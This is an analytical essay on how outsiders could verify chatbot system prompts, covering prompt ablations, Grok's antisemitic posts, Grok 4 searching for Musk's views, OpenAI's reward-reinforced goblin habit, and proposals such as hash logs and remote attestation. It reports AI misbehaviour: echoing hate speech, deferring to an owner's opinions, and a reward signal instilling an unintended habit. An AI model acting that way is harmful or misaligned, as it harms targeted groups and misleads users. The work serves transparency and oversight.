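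Wang and colleagues treat each of these results as a false accusation, because a customer would wrongly conclude that the provider had substituted another model. But someone investigating prompts would count the same results as successes, since the text had changed and the test detected it. Some of the 11 Llama endpoints that Gao and colleagues flagged may also have been running the right weights with a few words added to the prompt.

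A test this sensitive is almost no use for checking Claude's published prompt. Anthropic's apps add so much unpublished text that comparing the app with an API call containing only the published prompt would almost certainly show a difference, even if Anthropic were using every published word.

It might help to run model equality testing, which compares wording, together with AgentProv, which compares the choice of tools. If the wording changes but the choice of tools doesn't, the prompt is a more likely cause than the weights. Wang and colleagues ran both tests on nine OpenRouter endpoints, and at six of them only model equality testing found a difference. Four of the six had reported surplus tokens, which fits a change in the prompt. The other two had not, and nobody outside the companies knows what those endpoints were running.

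The theory also fails in a case where the cause is known. When Wang and colleagues compressed the weights of one model, Qwen2.5-7B, to about a quarter of their usual precision, model equality testing found a difference and AgentProv did not, which is the pattern one would expect from a changed prompt. AgentProv also reported a difference for two of six models when the researchers added instructions typical of coding tools without changing the weights. They therefore warn against treating a positive result as proof of substitution.

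### An instruction and twenty replies

Testing for a single instruction is more practical, because the tester can choose one with a visible effect. Suppose a company's published prompt tells its chatbot to give the address of the support site whenever someone asks about message limits. An outsider asks about message limits many times through the API. The address appears in 60% of the replies with the full published prompt and in 20% with that instruction removed. The outsider then asks the same question in 20 separate chats in the company's app, and 14 of the replies include the address.

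The likelihood ratio measures how much better one explanation predicts this result than the other. Each reply that includes the address is 0.6 / 0.2 = 3 times as likely if the instruction is present, and each reply that doesn't is 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5 times as likely. For 14 of one and 6 of the other, the ratio is

3¹⁴ × 0.5⁶ = 4,782,969 / 64 ≈ 75,000

So even someone who had put the odds at 100 to 1 that the company was not using the instruction should now put them at about 750 to 1 that it is, provided these are the only two possibilities.

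The 14 replies don't confirm that the published text is in use. The app could be running an unpublished version of the prompt that tells the chatbot in different words to mention the support site. If that version also produced the address 60% of the time, it would predict the replies as well as the published text does, and asking more questions on the subject would not distinguish the two. If it produced the address 70% of the time, it would fit slightly better, making the replies about 1.5 times as likely. A tool description, a reminder from a classifier, or a newer snapshot of the model that had learned the habit in training could have the same effect.

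Rules against quoting lyrics have appeared in both Claude's published prompt and the extracted search instructions. A tester could therefore find that Claude refuses to quote lyrics very often without learning which of the two texts produced the refusals.

Testing many instructions at once narrows the possibilities. If thirty separate quirks of the published prompt all showed up in the app at the expected rates, the app would be unlikely to be using a completely different text. A lightly edited version would still explain the results well, and is probably what Anthropic uses in most of its chats. Testers can therefore get a fairly good answer about whether the prompt is roughly the published one, but they can't tell whether it is exactly that text or has, for example, an extra paragraph.

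Negative results are also ambiguous. If only 4 of the 20 replies had included the address, the ratio would have been 3⁴ × 0.5¹⁶, or roughly 800 to 1 against the instruction being present. But the instruction might still be there, and some unpublished text might be overriding it. The extracts for Opus 4.8 suggest this could happen with this question.

The rates may not carry over from the API to the app. A different temperature would change them, and so would a long prompt full of tool instructions that compete with the published text for influence on the reply. The 20 chats also have to be independent, which they may not be if the account has memory switched on and the chatbot saves the fact that this user keeps asking about message limits.

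A test result applies only to the day and account on which the tester collected it. The X bot ran on retired instructions for 16 hours, and a test on the afternoon before or in the following week would have missed them. To catch such an episode, someone would have to sample replies continuously and already know how often the bot normally gave each kind of reply.

### How much help the companies give

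These statistical tests are easier if the tester knows which snapshot of the model the app is running. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, found that companies don't provide this information. They scored nine companies that sell access to their own models on 29 questions about how well outsiders can follow changes to a model after its release. They used public documents and ordinary API access up to about May 2026.

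Seven of the nine also run a chatbot, and none of the seven states which dated snapshot its chatbot is using at a given time. Abraham and Bucknall didn't count a product name such as "GPT-5", which may be a little harsh on Anthropic. Since the 4.6 generation, each of Anthropic's model names in the API has referred to one fixed snapshot, so a user who sees the same name in the app could reasonably guess, but not confirm, that the snapshot is the same. Mistral was the only one of the seven to include changes to its chatbot in its developer changelog.

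None of the nine companies gives outsiders a way to check that the model answering an API request is the one described in the company's safety evaluation. Anthropic came closest by naming the snapshot it had evaluated, but customers still have to trust that the API serves that snapshot with the same prompt and classifiers. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5 discusses "gpt-5-main" and "gpt-5-thinking" without specifying which dated version produced its results, while the API offers a version dated 7 August 2025. DeepSeek kept one model name in its API for nineteen months while the model behind it went through ten documented releases.

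This finding is about safety evaluations, not system prompts. Abraham and Bucknall left the content of prompts out of their scoring because outsiders can't inspect production prompts. OpenAI got the highest total, 23 points out of 37, although it publishes no prompt for ChatGPT. Anthropic got 20 and xAI 15. So the scorecard is a poor guide to which company is most open about its instructions. But it matters to anyone trying to verify a prompt, because if customers can't tell which model is answering, a difference between the app and the API could come from the model as easily as from the prompt.

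One person did the scoring, and a co-author then checked whether the evidence supported it. The paper has small slips, such as giving both three and four as the number of companies that document changes in the behaviour of particular versions. The zeros are more reliable than the totals because the researchers searched specifically for counterexamples and recorded the near misses.

Companies may also object to the testing itself. In six of the nine cases, Abraham and Bucknall found terms of service that could restrict it, and the six include both of the companies that have regularly published their chatbots' prompts. Cohere's terms prohibit using the service for benchmarking. The other five, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI, have clauses against building competing products, which a company might read broadly enough to cover someone who was only measuring its model. A journalist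 who asks Claude the same question 20 times runs little risk, but a university that wanted to send thousands of automated queries might want a lawyer's opinion first. In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under a clause against building competing products, and press reports at the time listed benchmarking among its concerns. OpenAI is a direct rival, so the case is not a close parallel.

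## Whether an instruction in the prompt caused the behaviour

Even if an outsider obtained a chatbot's complete system prompt, finding a suspicious line in it would not establish why the chatbot misbehaved. To call the line the cause, an investigator has to show that the behaviour appears with the line and disappears without it, while everything else stays the same.

### Testing one line

An ablation is the direct way to show this. If *c* is the whole input, *c*₀ the same input without the line, and *B* the set of bad replies, the effect of the line is

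P(*y* ∈ *B* | *c*, *θ*) − P(*y* ∈ *B* | *c*₀, *θ*)

The weights *θ* are the same in both terms, so the tester has to use one snapshot of the model. The sampling settings, the conversation and any search results also have to match. If the bot reads X before it answers, the tester has to save the posts it read and give the same ones to both versions, because a search an hour later would return different posts.

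Because the model samples its replies, one reply from the prompt with a given line and one from the prompt without it show very little. If the line raises the rate of bad replies from 2% to 30%, about 30 replies from each version are usually enough to detect the increase. If it raises the rate from 1% to 2%, the tester needs more than 2,000 from each.

Deleting a line also changes the input in ways unrelated to the line's meaning. Wang and colleagues detected a change in some models' wording when the system message was a single space. A careful tester would therefore also delete unrelated lines of similar length to see how much the replies change.

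Another mistake is to decide which line to blame after seeing the results. Suppose a company removes each of 60 lines in turn, asks 100 questions each time, and gets bad replies 10% of the time whatever it removes. There is about a three-in-four probability that at least one removal will produce 4 bad replies or fewer by chance alone. The removed line would seem to have been causing bad replies until somebody repeated the test with new questions.

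*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) describes a test with both precautions, though for a different kind of ablation, in which researchers switch off attention heads, small components inside a model. The researchers chose five of 144 heads using one set of data, tested them on another, and compared them with randomly chosen heads. The effect held up, but they could not firmly show that it was specific to the task they were studying. Similarly, if deleting a line from a prompt made a chatbot less hateful, the deletion might also have made the chatbot duller on every subject.

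### A line that Anthropic measured

The best public example of a company testing one line of a prompt is in Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, an April 2026 post about a month of complaints that its coding assistant had got worse. Opus 4.7 tends to be wordy, so when Anthropic released the model on 16 April, it added an instruction to Claude Code's prompt to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and no more than 100 in a final reply, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic had tested the change for several weeks and found no loss of quality.

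While investigating the complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt to see what each one did, using a broader set of evaluations than before. One evaluation showed that the length limits caused a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April. The earlier tests had missed this effect, so a company's statement that a line did no harm is only as reliable as the tests behind it.

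Anthropic gives outsiders far more evidence here than they usually get. It names the line, gives the size of the drop and reports the same result on two sets of weights, which makes chance a less likely explanation. It doesn't say what the evaluation measured, how many tasks it contained, or whether 3% means three percentage points. Only one of the evaluations seems to have shown the drop, so the selection problem may apply here too. In its summary, Anthropic blames the line "in combination with other prompt changes" but doesn't list them.

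The prompt caused only part of the trouble. On 4 March Anthropic had lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it answers. From 26 March a bug made Claude lose its earlier reasoning on every turn once a session had been idle for more than an hour, so it became forgetful and repeated itself. These faults and the length limits affected different users at different times, and together they looked like one general decline.

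Searching Claude Code's prompt in March would not have revealed the cause, which was a bug elsewhere. Even with access to everything, Anthropic needed more than a week to find it, partly because two unrelated experiments had made it harder to reproduce.

### xAI's ablations of July 2025

xAI's explanation for Grok's antisemitic posts is much harder to assess. The company wrote that it had run "multiple ablations and experiments to pinpoint the main culprits", and named three lines from its retired instructions. Willison (2025) and Engadget reproduce its account of what they did. There are no rates in it, no transcripts and no number of trials. xAI also doesn't say which snapshot it tested, or whether it used the threads in which the bot had gone wrong.

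xAI has asserted that the behaviour appeared with the lines and went away without them, but an outsider can't tell how much it changed or whether anything else changed too. xAI could have used the same words if bad replies had fallen from 30% to zero, which would strongly support its account, or from 30% to 20%, which would mean that most of the problem had other causes.

The effects xAI describes don't match the lines very closely either. Ignoring Grok's core values to be engaging and going along with hate speech in a thread both fit the instructions about tone and engagement. But xAI attributes no separate effect to the line about not being afraid to offend the politically correct, although it lists that line first. It also refers to an instruction to "follow the tone and context", but none of the three lines uses those words. This is probably a loose paraphrase, but the difference matters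 because an ablation tests exact wording.

It is also unclear whether xAI removed the lines separately or together. If the line about tone and the line about engagement were each enough to make Grok echo a hateful thread, removing one at a time would change nothing, and a tester would wrongly conclude that neither was responsible. If Grok misbehaved only when it had both, removing either one would stop the behaviour, and each would look like the whole cause. Testing every combination of the three lines would take eight versions of the prompt, which is not many for a company that can generate thousands of replies in an hour.

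The fact that the posts stopped is weak evidence about what caused them. xAI had taken the bot offline, removed the old code and "refactored the entire system". Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* reports that xAI had also announced that it had acted "to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X", which sounds like an output filter. Any one of these measures might have stopped the posts, whatever their cause.

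Tests from before the faulty update would show how the bot behaved without the retired lines. In the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), published by Senator Hickenlooper's office, senators asked xAI whether its evaluations before the updates of 14 May and 4 July had shown any signs of trouble. If xAI had tested the bot on the same hostile threads in early July, it could have published those results alongside its ablations.

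Some independent evidence supports xAI's explanation. In *No, Grok, No*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, noted that by all reports only the public bot had gone wrong, not the private Grok app. If both ran the same weights, something else must have caused the difference. It could have been the three lines, the posts the bot reads before it replies, or the greater effort people make to provoke a bot that answers in public. But nobody outside xAI knew whether the weights were the same.

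### What the weights contribute

xAI claimed more than an ablation can show. It emphasised that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model", as the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *xAI apologizes for Grok's extremist antisemitic posts* records. But an ablation keeps the weights fixed. It can show that a line made a difference to this model, and it can't show that the line would have made the same difference to another one. xAI's earlier statement had pointed the other way, since it thanked X's users for helping it find where "training could be improved".

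Ian Bicking's objection that other models "can't be pushed" into Nazism by a prompt tweak is about this gap. His objection suggests a different experiment, which keeps the instructions and changes the model. If Claude or ChatGPT were given the same instructions and threads and did not praise Hitler, the weights would have to be part of the explanation.

Others with relevant experience agreed. Mowshowitz was "very confident" that adding the line on GitHub about politically incorrect claims to the prompts of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini would not have done anything like this. Solomon Messing, a research professor at New York University who used to work at Twitter, told Engadget that a change in training was a more likely cause than a system prompt. He said that relying on one line of a prompt to prevent hateful replies would be "like attaching the wings to a plane with duct tape", and that he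 would try to prevent them in post-training, or at least run a separate model to catch them.

Mowshowitz also quotes a pseudonymous poster called roon, who thinks it is hard to prompt a model out of its ingrained habits, worldview and taboos. If that's right, a model that drops its taboo on Nazism after a few sentences can't have had a very strong one.

This is a good argument, but its main premise is untested. Bicking, Mowshowitz and Messing all wrote before xAI named the three retired lines, so they were judging the line on GitHub, which probably wasn't the trigger. An instruction to reflect the tone of a post is more dangerous in a thread full of Nazis than an instruction to make well-substantiated claims. None of the three mentions testing either set of lines on another company's model, which anyone with API access could do in an afternoon. Messing himself said it is hard to guard fully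 against "jailbreaking", in which users talk a model out of its restrictions, so other models are probably easier to sway than Bicking's "can't" suggests.

Instructions alone can also change a chatbot a great deal. In July 2025 OpenAI gave ChatGPT a study mode that guides students through a problem and declines to do their homework for them. Willison, in *54 posts tagged “system-prompts”*, was struck that OpenAI had created a whole new feature out of a prompt. But study mode is weak evidence against Bicking, because a model can easily play a patient tutor after ordinary training, whereas companies train models to refuse to praise Hitler.

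The better reply to him is that a line in the prompt can trigger a behaviour even if the disposition comes from the weights. If someone strikes a match in a room with a gas leak, both the match and the leak cause the explosion. Which one an investigator names depends on the comparison. If xAI is right, the retired instructions were the difference between Grok on Monday afternoon and Grok on Tuesday morning. If Grok and Claude were given identical instructions, any difference in their behaviour would come mostly from the weights. xAI and Bicking could therefore both be correct, though xAI would have to drop the word "independent".

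#### Dividing the blame

Suppose a company changes a chatbot's prompt and its weights in the same week, and complaints follow. The company then sends the same hostile messages to all four combinations of old and new prompt and weights, and counts the bad replies from each.

| | Old weights | New weights |
|---|---|---|
| Old prompt | 1% | 2% |
| New prompt | 9% | 30% |

The rate has risen by 29 points, from 1% to 30%. Changing only the prompt raises it to 9%, a gain of 8 points, and changing only the weights raises it to 2%, a gain of 1 point. The other 20 points appear only when both change, so no further measurement would assign them to the prompt or the weights alone.

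The company could truthfully describe these results in quite different ways. Restoring the old prompt while keeping the new weights would cut the rate from 30% to 2%, so the company could attribute 28 of the 29 points to the prompt. Restoring the old weights while keeping the new prompt would cut the rate to 9%, so the company could attribute 21 points to the weights. These figures add up to 49 because both include the 20 points that appear only when the new prompt and new weights are combined. An ablation of the prompt on the live system, which is what xAI seems to have run, will always include those 20 points in the prompt's share.

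Even the figure of 20 depends on the assumption that the separate effects should add. The new prompt multiplies the rate by 9 and the new weights double it. Someone who expected the effects to multiply would predict 1% × 9 × 2 = 18%, leaving only 12 points to explain.

Only xAI could fill in a table like this for July 2025, and outsiders don't know whether the weights had changed. Wyatt Walls, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thought Musk's posts suggested that xAI was fine-tuning the model (training it further).

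Walls also noticed that xAI had made a much larger change to the published prompt two days earlier, removing lines that told Grok to be cautious about X posts and search results. If that removal contributed to the bad replies, neither reading the current prompt nor removing lines from it would reveal the cause. A tester would have to restore the old lines and see whether the bad replies stopped.

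The evidence on Anthropic's length limits is closer to complete because the company tested two models with and without the instruction. Scores fell 3% for both, so the instruction seems to have harmed both models about equally, though this is based on one evaluation.

#### The New York Times's test of Grok

Outsiders can compare a chatbot's answers with and without its system prompt if the company publishes the prompt and sells the model through an API. The New York Times did this with Grok. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*, reporters put 41 questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, to Grok under successive prompts and to a business version that runs without them. The business version's answers were much more neutral, and similar to those of ChatGPT or Gemini.

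The Decoder concludes that the public Grok's slant results from deliberate editorial choices. This is reasonable for the slant, since the answers changed with the prompts and became more neutral without them. But the prompts did not have the same effect on every subject. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) quotes the Times as finding that, by 11 July, about a third of the answers, mostly on social issues, had moved to the left. The Decoder makes the weaker claim that Grok still leaned left on those issues. If the answers moved left under instructions meant to move them right, xAI's staff could not reliably predict the effect of their edits.

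The Times's test can't show much about what caused the Nazi posts. A survey question asked through an API doesn't include a thread of hateful posts for the model to imitate, so the lines that xAI blamed would have had little effect.

### Lines that treat a symptom

A prompt may mention a strange behaviour because the company is trying to stop it. Breunig's hotfixes were lines like this. A reader who later finds such a line can easily mistake it for the cause of the behaviour, as two well-documented cases show.

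#### Grok 4's searches for Musk

When users noticed in July 2025 that Grok 4 was looking up Musk's opinions, Willison paid for an account to check. He asked it for a one-word answer on which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine. Grok searched X for Musk's posts on the subject and answered "Israel". According to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025), questions about abortion and the First Amendment also set off searches for Musk, but a question about the best type of mango did not.

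Willison looked for an instruction to follow Musk, but found no mention of him in Grok's prompt or in the instructions that Grok gave for its search tool. Grok readily repeated the prompt, in which xAI asked it to search for sources representing all sides of a controversy. Willison guessed that the model had inferred whom to consult from information that it was Grok 4, that xAI had built it, and that Musk owns xAI. Four days later xAI gave essentially the same explanation.

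The prompt may still have contributed. It opens by identifying the model as "Grok 4 built by xAI", and Willison's explanation requires the model to have that information. Without the line, Grok might not have searched for Musk, or it might have had the information from training and searched anyway. Neither Willison nor xAI reports testing the prompt without it. If the line did matter, readers of the prompt would be unlikely to suspect it, since almost every chatbot's prompt names its maker.

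Small changes to the question had large effects. When Willison asked whom "one" should support instead of whom Grok supported, Grok ignored the request for a single word, ran five searches and gave a long answer with a table of arguments on each side. When another user asked the original question, Grok searched for its own past statements and answered "Palestine". These single tries show that the behaviour varies, but not how often Grok consulted Musk.

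As a remedy, xAI added a line to the prompt, quoted by Willison (2025), that requires answers to come from Grok's "independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. Anyone who first opened the repository after that would have seen Musk's name in the prompt and might have wrongly concluded that the line caused Grok to search for his views. The developer's comment about a fix to the model pointed to the model as the source. Without that comment, a reader would have needed the earlier version of the prompt to see that the searches began before the line was added.

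#### The goblins in Codex

In April 2026, an instruction against talking about goblins was found in Codex's prompt. Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* rightly took it for a correction of the model's past habits, but the instruction could not show where the habit came from. A day or so later, OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explained the origin in unusual detail.

After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, OpenAI found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and of "gremlin" by 52%. With GPT-5.4, the company noticed that mentions of these creatures were concentrated among users who had chosen a personality called "Nerdy". This personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's replies and 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, so Nerdy replies mentioned goblins at about 78 times the rate of other replies.

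OpenAI thinks the Nerdy prompt explains only part of the habit, although an investigator with only the evidence above would have blamed it. The prompt told the model to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world, but the parts OpenAI quotes don't mention goblins. While training the model to adopt the personality, OpenAI used a reward signal, an automatic score that training pushes the model to increase. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, this signal tended to score answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins higher than other answers to the same problem.

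OpenAI then measured how often the model mentioned the creatures at successive points in training, with the Nerdy prompt and without it. The rate rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases, so the habit had spread to replies for which OpenAI had never rewarded it. The company suspects that the habit reinforced itself because the model's answers, including those that mentioned goblins, later became training material.

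This is a real version of the two-by-two table, with earlier and later weights in place of old and new. The rate of goblins grew by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt, so the effects of the prompt and training multiplied. To use invented figures, if training tripled the rate in Nerdy replies from 2% to 6%, it also tripled the rate elsewhere from 0.02% to 0.06%. The prompt made the habit conspicuous, but training increased it even without the prompt.

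OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking then mentioned the creatures less often. But GPT-5.5, which never had the personality, mentioned them more than GPT-5.4 did without it, so removing the prompt had not ended the behaviour. OpenAI had by then also removed the reward signal and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training. Codex was about to ship with that model, so the company added the line about goblins.

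All of this rests on OpenAI's word, as the July 2025 explanation rested on xAI's. But OpenAI gave rates, described the comparison it had made, and published a command that starts Codex without the lines mentioning goblins. Anyone can run Codex on the same tasks with and without those lines and count how often it mentions the creatures. If OpenAI is right, the mentions should become more common without the lines, whereas they would become rarer if the lines had caused them.

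## What would tie a published prompt to the running system

Anyone can test OpenAI's account of the goblins, because Codex runs on the user's own computer and OpenAI published a way to start it without the relevant lines. Outsiders can't run the same test on Claude's website or Grok's bot on X, because the companies' servers supply the prompt. For a published prompt to be equally convincing there, the company would have to provide some evidence that its servers are using it. There are several ways to do this, and the more convincing ones take more work.

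### Publishing on deployment

The easiest way to tie a published prompt to the running system is to update the public repository automatically, as Willison suggested to xAI. If a repository then went ten months without a change, as xAI's had by September 2026, it would mean that the prompt was the same or that somebody had turned the software off.

To catch text like xAI's retired lines, which came from outside the prompt file, the software would have to copy the full input just before the model reads it. But by then the input also contains users' messages and memories. The company would have to remove those before publishing, and the code that does this could remove too much.

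Automatic publication protects readers from an honest company's carelessness, but it does little to stop a dishonest company from publishing from one system and running another. Commit dates are also weak evidence, because anyone who maintains a repository can fake them. When Willison turned Anthropic's archive into a browsable history, he had Claude Code give the entries fake commit dates so that they would appear in order. He was open about this, and it did no harm.

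### Fingerprints

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short number that serves as its fingerprint. SHA-256, the most widely used, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Changing even one letter of the text gives a very different fingerprint. For example, the fingerprint of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to work backwards from a fingerprint to the text.

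A company can use this to commit itself to a prompt without publishing it. It takes the prompt *p*, generates a long random string *r*, and computes

*h* = H(*r* followed by *p*)

The company publishes *h* today and keeps *r* and *p* private. If people later dispute what the chatbot was told, the company gives *r* and *p* to an auditor, who runs the same function on them. If the result is *h*, then *p* is the text the company committed to. Changing even a comma would give a completely different result. To cheat, the company would need to find two texts that give the same *h*, which takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts. At a billion billion attempts a second, that would take roughly ten trillion years.

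The random string stops people from guessing the prompt. Without it, a rival with an old copy could try thousands of likely edits and see whether any produced the new fingerprint. The advantage of leaving it out is that anyone who had extracted the prompt could check their copy against the fingerprint, avoiding the circular reasoning that makes leaked and official texts poor evidence for each other. But the copy would have to be perfect, and even the best Claude extract that Patsakis and colleagues compared matched only 94% of the official text.

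A commitment proves that the company had a particular text by a particular date. It doesn't prove that the chatbot was using it. A company could also commit to ten different prompts and later show the auditor the most innocent one. The remedy is a log with one current entry for each version of each product, where the company has to account for every entry and can't quietly remove any. To get this, the company computes each new state of the log from the previous one:

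*L*ₙ = H(*L*ₙ₋₁ followed by *h*ₙ)

If the company deletes or alters an old entry, every later value changes. Anyone who saved the latest value on Tuesday can recompute the chain on Friday and check whether the company has rewritten it. The daily job that already copies Anthropic's prompt pages could save this value too, which would give each entry a date that doesn't depend on the company.

xAI had no such log in July 2025. If its servers had logged the fingerprint of the X bot's standing instructions at the last step before the model, outsiders could have compared the log with GitHub.

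| Time (Pacific) | Change on GitHub | Entry in the imagined log |
|---|---|---|
| 6 July, 4:01 pm | xAI adds the lines on media bias and political incorrectness | New fingerprint, which matches the GitHub text if xAI used it |
| 7 July, 11 pm | None | New fingerprint that matches nothing on GitHub |
| 8 July, about 3 pm | None | None, because xAI has disabled the bot |
| 8 July, night | xAI deletes the "politically incorrect" line | None until the bot returns |

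The log would not have shown the retired lines. But by the time Fortune reported on users who blamed the GitHub text, the unexplained entry would have been there for almost nine hours, and a reporter could have asked xAI about it. Later that week, when xAI quoted three lines, an auditor could have checked that they were in the text behind that entry.

#### Dates, features and experiments

Real prompts are harder to fingerprint because they keep changing. The template for Fable 5.1 has a placeholder for the date and time, so the filled-in text could have a new fingerprint every minute. Memories also make the text unique to each user. A log of these fingerprints would have millions of entries, and no auditor could check them without reading users' private memories.

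A company would therefore have to fingerprint the template before software fills it in, and the fingerprint would not cover the text that goes into the slots. A template that ended with a slot for "additional guidance" would have the same fingerprint whether the slot was empty or held an instruction to praise the company's owner. An auditor would also need a list of the values each slot can take, or the code that chooses them. A date slot is easy to check, but the tone-preference block at the end of Anthropic's Opus prompts would need more explanation.

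A prompt with ten optional features has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible versions. Instead of fingerprinting every version, the company could fingerprint the core prompt and each feature's block separately, eleven fingerprints in all, and give each user a receipt listing the blocks in use. If Claude had searched the web, the user would see the search block on the receipt and could check whether the core prompt listed with it was the published one.

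Receipts would also expose experiments. If two people with identical settings got different receipts, they would know that Anthropic was giving them different instructions, though not what the difference was. Without receipts, the log would show only that three versions were live that week, not which one had produced a particular odd reply. Companies would probably dislike this, since rivals could count their experiments. Users would also still have to trust the receipt, because the company's server would write it. Abraham and Bucknall make the same point about the model name that an API returns with each reply, which customers cannot check.

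### Versions named by their contents

According to Abraham and Bucknall, Replicate, a company that hosts other developers' models, already identifies each deployment by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available through its API. Any change to a deployment therefore gives it a new name, whereas DeepSeek kept one name across ten releases.

If a chatbot company packaged the prompt, tools and weights together and named the package this way, outsiders could run an old configuration again, which no log of prompts lets them do. They could have tested the Grok of 7 July and the Grok of 8 July on hostile threads and counted the results, without relying on xAI's account of its ablations. They would still need saved copies of the posts the bot had read.

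The hash fixes which version the name refers to, but someone who only sends requests to the API still has to trust that Replicate runs that version. Abraham and Bucknall therefore slightly overstate the case when they write that an evaluator who records the hash can later verify that the deployment is identical to the one evaluated. Still, Replicate has little reason to cheat, and the arrangement rules out the unannounced substitutions that cause most of the problems.

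Keeping old versions running costs money, and companies retire models quickly. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, though Amazon's cloud service listed it until 10 September. Companies also have an obvious reason not to keep selling a bot that praises Hitler, but they could restrict such a version to researchers, who are most likely to want it.

### Remote attestation

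None of these methods confirms that the company's computers are running what it has recorded. Remote attestation, in which hardware signs a statement about the software it is running, is the only technical method here that addresses this problem directly. The best-known large deployment is Apple's system for AI tasks that are too big for a user's phone or computer.

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes a way to check what code a server is running. Each server runs only code that Apple has signed, and a security chip takes fingerprints of that code, which Apple calls measurements. Apple publishes the measurements in an append-only log. Before a phone sends a request, it checks the server's certificate and compares the server's measurements with the log. If they match, the phone encrypts the request so that only that server can decrypt it. Otherwise, it doesn't send the request. Staff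 can't log in to a running server to change anything, and the server can't load additional software.

Apple also publishes the software, since the log would be of little use if nobody could see what was logged. It does so within 90 days of logging the software or when the update becomes available, whichever is sooner. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools that let researchers check the log for consistency, download each release and run it on a Mac.

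Apple built this to protect users' privacy, and it does not verify prompts. The phone sends the prompt as part of the request, along with the choice of model and its settings. A researcher who wanted to read Apple's standing instructions would therefore have to look at the phone's software as well as the server's.

A chatbot company could also include the prompt template in the measured software. Changing one line would then change the measurement, and users' apps would not connect until the company had logged the new version. In xAI's case, the published software would have included the retired lines that its code put back into use, though a reader would have had to notice that the code could still reach them. Better still, the server could send each user the prompt it had assembled for that chat, or a fingerprint of it. The user could trust what the server sent because the software would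 be public and the hardware would confirm that the server was running it.

Attestation would come close to settling whether a published prompt is in use, but it wouldn't cover search results, which come from other people's websites. A classifier or a second model on another server would need its own attestation. Apple mostly publishes compiled programs, with source code for only some of the security-critical parts, so it would take specialists to find out what the software does with a prompt. For people who use a chatbot in a browser, the code doing the checking would be code that the company sends them each time.

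Users would also have to trust whoever makes the hardware. Apple makes both the hardware and the promises, although it says that an outside observer monitors how it checks the servers before they go into use. A chatbot company could use another company's hardware, and Apple mentions that Intel and Amazon offer attestation.

Apple also hides users' identities from the equipment that directs requests, so that nobody can steer a particular person to a compromised server. The same protection in a chatbot would make it difficult to give one journalist a politer prompt than other users get. This part of the design would be harder to copy, though, because a chatbot with accounts and memory has to know whose memories to load.

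### Why companies keep prompts private

Companies that withhold prompts can argue that attackers who know the safety rules will get round them more easily, that competitors will copy the work, and that ordinary users will game the rules.

The security argument for keeping prompts secret is strongest for a few kinds of text. AI Futures Project's *Make The Prompt Public* gives the hypothetical example of an instruction not to mention an obscure paper on making nuclear weapons cheaply. Publishing that instruction would lead people to the paper. The article proposes that companies black out such passages, explain why, and have outside experts confirm that the blacked-out text contains nothing else.

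Gaming of published rules is a problem, as Alex Georges's criticism of Grok's rule to "assume good intent" showed, but a company can often write a rule that still works after people have read it. For example, Claude's published exception for songs from before 1929 is hard to exploit because Claude is supposed to judge a song's age for itself.

The trade-secret argument looks weak when hobbyists have already extracted most of the popular prompts. Rivals can read the extracts, so secrecy mainly inconveniences people who want a reliable text. A company may still have a legal reason to withhold its prompt, because trade-secret law generally protects only information that its owner has tried to keep secret.

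A company that accepts all three reasons can still let others verify its prompt. It can publish a fingerprint of the prompt and show the text to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement. The auditor can then confirm that the text matches the fingerprint and that it contains, for example, no instruction to favour the company's owner. If the company publishes a separate fingerprint for each block, it can reveal the harmless blocks and withhold the rest.

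Under this compromise, the public can't judge the rules for itself. If Claude refused to draw a child's birthday banner, the parent couldn't learn why from a fingerprint, and an auditor might see nothing wrong with the rule. The compromise therefore suits a list of dangerous papers but not most of what is in Claude's prompt.

AI Futures Project also considers whether a company might publish one prompt and run another. It argues that lying to the public is already risky, because regulators, investors and journalists punish it, and that whistleblower protection would make it riskier. This is persuasive about deliberate fraud, which would require several employees to stay silent. It doesn't help with the one mismatch that xAI is known to have had, because by xAI's account nobody there intended it, so there would have been no whistleblower during the 16 hours it lasted.

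### What regulators see

European officials can see system prompts that companies don't publish. Under Measure 7.1 in the safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), signatories include the system prompt in their reports to the AI Office. The report is due by the time the model goes on the market, though companies acting in good faith may take up to 15 more business days. Companies may redact the report only where national security law requires it, and EU confidentiality rules apply once it is submitted. The public is entitled to a summary at most, from which companies may remove commercially sensitive material and anything that would weaken their safeguards, so a company can comply without publishing any of its prompt.

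The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories of the whole Code, including Microsoft and Amazon but not Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba or Zhipu. Bertuzzi (2025) writes in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that companies that sign can expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, so some may have signed for reasons other than openness.

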